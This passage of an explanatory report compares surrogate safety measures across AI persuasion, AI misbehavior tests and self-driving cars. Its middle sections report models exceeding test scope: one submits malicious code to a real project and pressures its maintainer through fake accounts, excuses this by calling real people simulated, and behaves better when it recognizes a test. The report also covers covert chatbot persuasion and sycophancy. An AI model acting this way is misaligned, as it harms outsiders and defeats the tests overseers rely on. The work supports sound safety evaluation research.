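Rivals can also try to reverse a change in opinion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, but that later corrections reversed the increase. Outside an experiment, somebody has to deliver the correction. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also point out that the companies supplying the models could decide which positions the models will argue for, which might leave the other side without an equally good chatbot.

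Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concludes from the lack of visible cases that AI's persuasive success in experiments does not carry over to the real world. That conclusion is too strong, because nobody could detect a shift of a tenth of a point, or even a whole point, in an election result without a comparison group. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, says only that AI probably doesn't out-persuade professionals in the real world, and stresses how hard this is to measure.

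### Why they may understate it

Small effects can add up if one chatbot has enough users. Suppose half of a country's voters use the same chatbot, and its owner makes it favor a candidate. If this moves 1 in 100 of those users from one candidate to the other, the margin between the candidates changes by one percentage point, which could decide a close election. The covert effect that Velez and colleagues measured was about this large, but it was on a policy question, and people may hold on to a candidate more firmly than to a view on policy.

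There is some evidence on how chatbots affect views of candidates, but it covers only stated preferences. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. A voter who moves from 10 to 14 will almost certainly still vote the same way. However, the shift was about four times that of an average political advertisement, and experiments in Canada and Poland found larger shifts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that recent models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Advertisements change vote choice by less than one point, according to *AI chatbots can persuade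 voters*, a commentary on this research.

The effect of repeated conversations is harder to judge because most experiments involve only one or two, while people may talk with a chatbot every day for years. The eight-week trial is the best test so far of repeated covert argument, and it found little cumulative effect. It did not test repeated open conversations, such as those a person might seek out with a chatbot they trust.

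The evidence that personal tailoring makes messages more persuasive is weak. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave models people's stated opinions and reasons, and in some versions also trained them on demographic and political details. This added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. Argyle and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages had little advantage over a single generic one. But a chatbot that stores months of private conversations would have far more information about its user than these models had.

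The petition experiments give a better reason to think that opinion scales don't measure some of the danger. A chatbot can change who votes or gives money by getting existing supporters to act, without changing anyone's mind. So although opinion shifts probably overstate the effect of covert argument in everyday use, they may understate how much AI could mobilize people who already agree.

### What a trial with votes or turnout would need

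Turnout is an easier endpoint to measure than vote choice, because many places record who voted but not whom they voted for. Earlier trials of campaign text messages have measured it. If half of the people in a trial would vote anyway, researchers need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 1 percentage point in turnout.

A trial needs far more participants if most people ignore the chatbot. Suppose a conversation raises turnout by 5 percentage points among those who have one, but only 73 in 8,000 people accept the invitation. The average effect among everyone invited is then less than a twentieth of a point, and a trial that randomly assigned invitations would need about 19 million people in each group. Researchers could instead recruit people who had already agreed to chat and randomly assign them to a political or a neutral conversation. About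 1,600 people in each group would be enough to detect the 5-point effect. A separate, much cheaper study could measure how many people accept.

To learn whether opinion change predicts turnout, researchers would also have to ask participants their opinions just after the conversation and repeat the comparison with many models and tactics. The petition experiments had only 15 and 8 conditions, so the correlations could still lie anywhere in a wide range.

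Vote choice is harder to study because ballots are secret. Researchers could ask people afterward how they voted, but the answer would be another self-report. They could also randomly assign whole voting districts and compare the official counts. That would take many districts, since results differ between them for other reasons. It would also take enough conversations in each district to affect the count.

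Covert trials also raise an ethical problem because participants have not consented. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a field experiment by University of Zurich researchers, secretly used AI to argue with Reddit users. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers acknowledged breaking the forum's rules but defended the work as socially important. An election trial would need participants' consent, and could assign equal numbers of people to arguments for each side to avoid favoring a candidate. The trial could still affect the election result if one side's arguments worked better, so it would be safer to run it in a race where the expected margin was far larger than any effect the trial could have.

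## Misbehavior in safety tests and misbehavior in use

Some safety tests measure what a model does, whereas persuasion experiments measure how people respond to it. Researchers put the model in a staged situation and count how often it deceives someone, sabotages its work or goes beyond its instructions. That rate is a surrogate for the target harm, which is how often the model will do the same things in real use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers such testing much harder than testing what a model can do, because the tester has to find out whether the model will misbehave when it gets the chance.

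The intervention is usually safety training, which could work like the drugs in CAST, improving the measurement without making anyone safer. This could happen through *evaluation awareness*, which means that a model recognizes, or says, that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, training that makes it better at recognizing tests will improve its score.

### A better score from the same conduct

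Suppose a model recognizes a share *q* of its tests. It misbehaves at rate *a* in those tests and at rate *b* in the others, so its overall test rate is

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test in 10% of safety tests. Its misbehavior rate in tests is then 18.2%. In real use it seldom has reason to suspect a test, so its rate there is close to 20%. Training that only halves the 20% rate lowers the test rate to 9.2%. Training that only makes the model suspect a test in 90% of safety tests lowers the test rate to 3.8%. A company that went by test rates would choose the second kind of training, and its model would misbehave in real use about twice as often as if it had chosen the first.

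### An attack during a test

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well AI models could hack. It asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

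Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people or organizations. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute was not sure at first when the model had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", so it might have taken the maintainer for a character in the exercise.

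Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code and inserted as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue while another AI model, which had no internet access, simulated the results of the first model's actions. They did this 25 times at each of nine levels of added information. In separate runs, they stopped the model and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

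With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. They point out that such an instruction would normally come from the user or the developer, and a model might follow it more reliably from them than from a summary of its own work.

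Asking a model what it thinks of an action is much quicker than letting it work for hours in a simulation. Here the quicker test would have given false reassurance, much as the Portuguese patients' plans poorly predicted what they did. Five of the other six models in this comparison also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said attacking would cause harm. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The results also depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and conduct in three models, including Mythos 5.

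The model's belief that the maintainer was simulated does not excuse it, because it had no good grounds for that belief. For example, it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, but the year really was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all favoring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish its task, but they had no access to the training and call their evidence indirect.

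### The same temptation in 100 scenarios

To learn whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target, and ran eight models through them. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The table also gives the main reason for not going through with an attack, taken from the models' written reasoning.

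| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
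| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but the last column suggests different reasons for it. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected an attack to be impractical, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might attack. OpenAI's two later models did attack more often. Opus 4.8's score may also be too low, since in 153 of its 200 runs it reached the limit on how much text it could process before the run ended.

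The scenarios are better suited to comparing models than to estimating a rate, so the 60% for Mythos 5 is not an estimate of how often it would attack outsiders in ordinary work. Each scenario began with a message describing earlier failed attempts at the challenge, which recreated the conditions of the incident and probably made drastic methods more likely. In the original test, 21% of runs included an unsanctioned action that affected outsiders, and most of these actions were presumably less serious than delivering malicious code.

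Even the comparison between models is doubtful if they differ in whether they treat the test as real. A model that treats its surroundings as fake may attack more readily than it would in real use, in which case the test exaggerates the danger. GPT-6 Astra described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of its runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the rest. Its score of 32% may therefore overstate the danger, although its attacks still went beyond its instructions. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) also reports that the test ran without the safeguards against hacking, which would probably have blocked much of this behavior.

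Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehavior as important evidence even when the model's output describes its surroundings as simulated. The incident supports this recommendation, since Mythos 5's output described a real person as simulated. OpenAI also found model reasoning that described the situation as a simulation in 0.76% of real use by its own staff.

### Better conduct or better recognition

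The opposite error occurs when a model behaves well because it realizes that testers are checking its conduct. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a check in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterward what the test was for, it identified a check on its conduct in 45% of its answers. The newer Anthropic models, which hardly ever attacked, suspected such a check much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explains the improvement.

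Suppose Opus 5.5 never attacked when it recognized the test, but otherwise attacked in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 did overall. A rough calculation then puts the chance of no attacks in 300 runs below 5% unless the model recognized the test at least 98% of the time. If the three runs of each scenario always had the same outcome, the required recognition rate would be 95%. So either Opus 5.5 recognized nearly every scenario or its conduct improved.

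Models may be able to tell many tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave transcripts of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's original reasoning for signs that it suspected its conduct was being tested, and for thoughts about how someone would grade or oversee it.

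| Source of the transcripts | Labeled a test when asked | Suspected a conduct test | Reasoned about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (earning a high score by defeating the purpose of the task) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Real use of ChatGPT | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |

GPT-5.2 could label almost every staged test correctly, but it mentioned its suspicions in at most about a quarter of them. A model's not mentioning a test is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one. A model that can label a finished transcript when asked also may not have thought about testing while it was working. Much of the labeling relied on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

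Anthropic examines a model's internal activity as well as what it writes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), gives the company's results for a set of automated audits. Awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 36% of Opus 5.5's transcripts, 35% of Mythos 5.1's and 32% of Opus 5's. If awareness influenced Opus 5.5 at most 36% of the time in UK AISI's scenarios, it could not explain the absence of attacks, and most of the improvement would be real. But the two sets of tests differ, and a long hacking challenge that repeatedly gives the model someone to attack may be easier to recognize as a test.

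For the newer Mythos 5.2, the figure rose to 43%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. A model might act more carefully because it suspects a test, or more carelessly because it thinks nothing is real, and both would count toward the 43%.

Researchers couldn't settle this by comparing runs in which the model mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't. The scenarios that make a model suspect a test may also be the ones with the crudest temptations, which it would resist anyway. Cardiologists had the same problem with patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress. Researchers would need to take one scenario, randomly vary how much it looks like a test, and measure whether the misbehavior rate changes. UK AISI varied what the model knew about the maintainer, but not how much the scenario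 looked like a test.

### Forecasts checked after release

A developer can also compare the surrogate with the target by predicting how often a model will misbehave and then counting how often it does after release. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from sexual content to deceiving users about tool use.

The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, from users who allowed such use of their data, and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader counted the misbehavior in these replies to forecast the rate after release. Once the model was released, the same grader counted misbehavior in its real conversations. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before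 looking at the real rates and made the others in retrospect.

Across 60 combinations of model and kind of misbehavior, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation alone doesn't show that the forecasts are a good surrogate, because most of the agreement could come from some kinds of misbehavior being far more common than others in every model. Predicting that each rate would stay the same would also give a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were closer than this simple prediction for only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehavior, and they were no better overall.

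A release decision depends on what the new model changes, and trial-level association also concerns change. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's standard tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, got it right in only 7 of the same 13, about as often as chance. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but it is some of the most direct evidence on whether a conventional safety test can predict changes in real use, and the standard tests did poorly. They covered only forbidden content, so the comparison doesn't extend to deception or sabotage.

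The forecasts may do better partly because the rebuilt conversations are the same kind the model gets in real use. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of the rebuilt conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. It suspected a check on its conduct in 0.007% of the rebuilt conversations and 0.018% of the real ones.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, so a company that relied on the forecast would have underestimated this behavior by a factor of about 21. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the rebuilt setting and the real one. They calculate that without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

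The agreement may also look better than it is because one AI grader supplied both the forecasts and the real rates. If the grader regularly misses some clever form of deception, it will miss it both before and after release, and the two rates will still agree. Williams and colleagues checked their graders but acknowledge that catching deception often depends on the model's reasoning revealing its intent.

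The main forecasts also leave out the uses that most resemble the UK incident. They cover single replies in ordinary chats and exclude business customers and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An agent may take hundreds of actions that depend on files and websites, and developers can't let an unreleased model take those actions on live systems. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the results of the actions, drawing on about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using Codex. With access to the original code and past records, the imitating model produced records that another model could not tell from real ones better than chance. When they reran GPT-5.4 in this setting, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real internal use.

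Outside researchers don't have such records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, which is better than chance but not by enough to base a release decision on.

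### Rare failures and unforeseen incidents

A company could learn little about the rarest failures from even a perfectly realistic forecast, as Kaur's arithmetic on clean test results suggests. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Yet a product with 100 million conversations a day would produce ten such failures in that time. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could oversample risky situations and correct for that in the estimate, but this would not help if a new ability gave the model opportunities to misbehave that no earlier conversation contained.

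Developers have learned of some serious misbehavior only by searching records afterward. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, separate from the one in the UK, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The partner told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the model was mistakenly connected to the real internet.

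Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth only in August, among transcripts the first search had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incident as serious. In most of those 481 million transcripts, the model had no way to reach an outside system, so four in 481 million is not a useful misbehavior rate. Calculating one would require a count of the times a model had the opportunity to misbehave.

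The search could also have missed incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its routine monitoring would probably not have flagged one of the four incidents, because the model's reasoning presented its actions as legitimate. Measured rates of misbehavior in real use therefore depend on imperfect detection. If training made models better at justifying their actions, the measured rate could fall both in tests and in use even if the models misbehaved as often as before.

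Earlier staged tests had looked for other kinds of misbehavior. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reported no confirmed sabotage in tests of four models. This does not contradict the July incident, in which a different model attacked outsiders to complete its task. But two of the four models often refused the work, and those refusals don't show what the models would have done if they had taken part. The results from the remaining runs have the same weakness as those of a drug trial that leaves out the patients who withdrew.

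### METR's judgment of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argues that catastrophic harm from misbehaving models is unlikely. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior, meaning a strong tendency to act against the developer's intentions, is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Tests of the model are the basis for only one of the four arguments for this claim. The others are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, and how Anthropic trained the models in question. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

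METR reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

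METR's review was fairly light. It relied only on the internal version of the report, without any testing of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Because of examples in the internal version that Anthropic withheld from the public, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than one would conclude from the public evidence.

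The reviewers also were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The nearest equivalent of the positive control in a QT study is to deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether the tests detect it. Anthropic concludes from its experiments with adversarially designed training only that severe unnoticed misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", compared with "very unlikely" from all four arguments together. And if limited ability is the main reason for thinking the risk is low, that reason will weaken as models become more capable, even if the test scores stay the same.

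## Crash rates of self-driving cars

METR had to guess at the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models because no such catastrophe has happened. Self-driving cars crash every week. Companies must report these crashes to US regulators, and police record crashes by human drivers, so researchers can check surrogate measures of danger against real injuries. Deaths in self-driving car crashes are still too rare for a firm comparison with human drivers.

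### From simulated crashes to deaths

The quickest measure is how often the software crashes in simulation. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has long used it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) counts simulated collisions in its analysis of 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators on board. Waymo also ran its software through reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a human had failed in all of these situations, so the test could not show which crashes the software would cause and a human would avoid.

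Events on real roads are better evidence, but the serious ones are rare. The table gives rough frequencies.

| Event | Miles per event | Whose driving |
|---|---|---|
| Test driver takes over from the software | 11,000 | Waymo's test cars, 2018 |
| Near-crash | 4,900 | People whose cars carried recorders |
| Crash of any severity | 17,000 | The same people |
| Police-reported crash | 300,000 | All US drivers, 2022 |
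| Crash with an injury | 265,000 | Drivers on the city streets that Waymo uses |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 4.8 million | The same drivers |
| Death | 83 million | All US drivers |

The rows cover different roads and drivers, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Injury crashes look more common than police-reported ones because the injury row covers busy city streets and includes an estimate of injuries not reported to police. The last row uses a recent US rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

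### Disengagements

California used to require companies to report each "disengagement" of a test car, meaning each time the software failed or safety required the test driver to take immediate control. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) points out that the rule did not clearly define "immediate" or "safe operation". Different teams reported different things, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019).

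People compared companies by the distance their cars drove between disengagements anyway. Waymo's rose from 5,600 miles to 11,000 in a year, and Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, increased its distance by 134% in 2019. Both companies still dismissed the measure. Claims Journal (2020) quotes Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, calling it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for the public.

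The disengagement rate a company reported depended on its test drivers as well as its software. Suppose the software makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, and cautious drivers also take over nine times in that distance to be safe. The company reports one disengagement per 1,000 miles. If it then tells drivers to wait until they are sure something is wrong, and the precautionary takeovers fall from nine to one, it reports one per 5,000 miles. The software is no better, and drivers who wait longer have less time to prevent a crash. A company could also lower its disengagement rate by testing on emptier roads.

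Cruise's later record shows that the measure was unreliable. Robohub had named Waymo and Cruise as the only companies whose numbers suggested real capability. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) later compared crash rates in San Francisco once both companies were running cars without drivers. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, and Cruise's crashed significantly more often. Cruise had driven only about 750,000 driverless miles. Self-driving companies also report minor bumps that human drivers often don't, which makes the comparison with humans unfair to Cruise but does not explain the gap between Cruise and Waymo.

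In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. California revoked the company's permit after claims that it had misrepresented the crash.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped disengagement reports in April 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. This criticism is sound, though the change deserves scrutiny because the industry had lobbied for it. Companies now report failures that prevent the software from driving reliably, cars that get stuck in traffic lanes, and hard braking by test cars.

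### Hard braking and near misses

According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a braking event counts if the car slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour) and decelerates at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second. The rule applies on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more. It covers cars under testing permits but not commercial services such as Waymo's.

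Road-safety researchers have better evidence for hard braking as a surrogate for crashes than anyone had for disengagements. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) compared hard-braking rates with police-reported crash rates on stretches of road in California and Virginia. Stretches with more hard braking tended to have more crashes, even after adjustment for road class, the presence of a ramp and changes in the number of lanes.

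Near misses also supply more data than crashes, but how much more depends on which crashes are counted. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) describes a study that recorded 34.5 million miles of ordinary driving. Software flagged possible incidents, and experts who watched the video confirmed about 7,000 near-crashes and 2,000 crashes. There were only 3.5 near-crashes for each crash, but many of the crashes were minor. Near-crashes were more than 50 times as common as injury crashes are on the streets where Waymo operates.

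The California and Virginia result is an association across places, similar to the individual-level association in medicine. A highway agency can use it to find dangerous roads, but it doesn't show that a change that reduces hard braking will also reduce crashes. *Framework for Highway Traffic Profiling using Connected Vehicle Data* (2022) summarizes an Indiana study that used hard braking as its measure of safety. Hard braking by cars turning left at one junction fell by 14% after engineers changed the signal so that drivers could turn only on a green arrow. To validate hard braking as a measure of safety, researchers would need crash counts before and after many such changes. The study's threshold for hard braking was also only 2.6 m/s², about half of California's, and a relation that holds for moderate braking may not hold for emergency stops.

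The relation between hard braking and crashes could be different again for self-driving cars. Software might react faster than a person and brake hard in time to avoid a crash that a person would have had. Software that fails to detect a pedestrian won't brake, so a count of hard braking would miss its worst mistakes. Hard braking can also cause crashes, because the car behind may not stop in time. The Assembly's briefing cites a study in which 58% of the self-driving crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Federal regulators investigated Cruise over inappropriate braking and closed the case after a software recall.

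### Waymo's injury crashes

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes two peer-reviewed papers in which Waymo's researchers compared its crash rate with that of human drivers. The first covered 7.1 million driverless miles and found that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 80% lower than human drivers' and its rate of police-reported crashes 55% lower. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

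By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven a total of 271.3 million miles. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Over the total distance, that is about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected for human drivers. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the figures are about 3 and 58. The reduction varies widely by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 expected.

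The human baseline starts from police reports and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. The researchers include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles whose miles are both in the total. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raise the number of injury crashes, assuming that 32% are never reported to the police.

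That last step is the easiest to question, since the 32% is a national estimate with no margin of error and may be wrong for these cities. Without this step, the human rate would be 0.68 × 3.77 = 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

A second criticism is that the baseline includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, as well as old cars. It is the right baseline for estimating what happens if Waymo replaces average driving, but a sober driver in a new car may want a different one. If careful drivers have half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate is still 64% lower than theirs. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer insurance claims for injuries than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

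The baseline also doesn't account for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison makes Waymo look worse than it should if its cars do more of their driving at night than other cars do, and better if they do less. The count of serious injuries depends on police reports, and Waymo leaves out a crash when it can't get the report in time. Because the count is only three, a few missing crashes would matter, though six more would still leave a reduction of about 84%.

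Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, question whether the comparison is independent. Only the operator has full mileage records, so the organization best able to make the comparison also has the most to gain from it. Waymo does publish its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. None of these criticisms comes close to explaining an 82% reduction, and there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets.

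### What 271 million miles can show about deaths

At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 3.3 deaths over the same distance. If Waymo's cars were equally deadly, they would have a 4% chance of no deaths, a 16% chance of one or none, and a 37% chance of two or fewer. No deaths would therefore be modest evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, and one or two deaths would not show whether they are.

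The Assembly's briefing counts two deaths in crashes that self-driving companies had reported since 2021. If both involved Waymo, the 95% interval for its death rate would be about 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, or from less than a tenth of the human rate to more than twice that rate. These counts include deaths regardless of who was at fault.

The national rate is a crude baseline, since it includes freeways and country roads. It also counts each death once, no matter how many vehicles were in the crash, which makes the human figure too low for a fair comparison. Even if 5 deaths were expected, two or fewer would happen by chance about one time in eight. Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because its cars have driven too few miles to detect a difference.

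In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the think tank RAND worked out how far self-driving cars would have to go to demonstrate their safety. If the true death rate is *λ* per mile, the chance of driving *m* miles without a death is e^(−*λm*). Setting that chance at 5% gives

*m* = 3.0 / *λ*.

At the rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this comes to 275 million miles without a death. Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far. However, driving this distance without a death could show only that its death rate is no worse than that of human drivers.

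Showing an improvement takes longer, as it does for the fatal heart rhythms that some drugs cause. If Waymo's cars cut deaths by 80%, about as much as they cut injury crashes, they would have to drive about 525 million miles to have at least an 80% chance of showing it. For a 20% cut, they would have to drive about 12 billion miles. Waymo drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it could reach 525 million in a little over a year, though with newer software than it started with.

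Until then, injury crashes have to stand in for deaths. They are a fairly good surrogate, since a fatal crash is an extreme kind of injury crash and Waymo's reduction is larger for serious injuries than for injuries in general. Waymo's cars also avoid the drinking, texting and speeding by human drivers that are leading causes of fatal crashes. But software could cause deaths in ways that seldom cause minor injuries first. Most crashes of Cruise's cars would have given no warning that one of the cars might drag a pedestrian. Some harm also involves no crash, such as when a stuck car delays an ambulance.

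### Freeways

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Similar incidents had happened before. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also describes a video of a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. On November 11, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It had offered them in five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

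The order is consistent with the 82% reduction, because that figure covers only city streets. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. Freeway driving involves higher speeds and overnight lane closures, and a record from city streets contains little evidence about either.

Adding the freeway miles to the average would not have revealed the problem. If 2% of Waymo's miles were on freeways and its injury rate there were five times its rate on city streets, its overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles. The overall rate would then be 81% below the same human baseline, instead of 82%.

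The DMV restricted Waymo because of what its cars did in work zones, without waiting for a crash rate. Until April, the DMV could formally sanction a company only by suspending or revoking its permit, but the new rules let it restrict the types of road a company can use. Waymo can ask the DMV to lift the restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem, but another 100 million miles on city streets would do little to support that request.

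## Methods for checking whether an AI harm measure is valid

Waymo's record on city streets was accurate but did not cover freeways. Similarly, OpenAI's tests of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o looked good but did not cover the fault that soon led the company to withdraw the update.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

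Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small share of users and comparing them with the rest, and those who tried it seemed to like it. The only doubts came from in-house experts who chat informally with each new model, some of whom felt that its behavior was slightly off. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's launch tests measured it. The company released the update because users had responded well.

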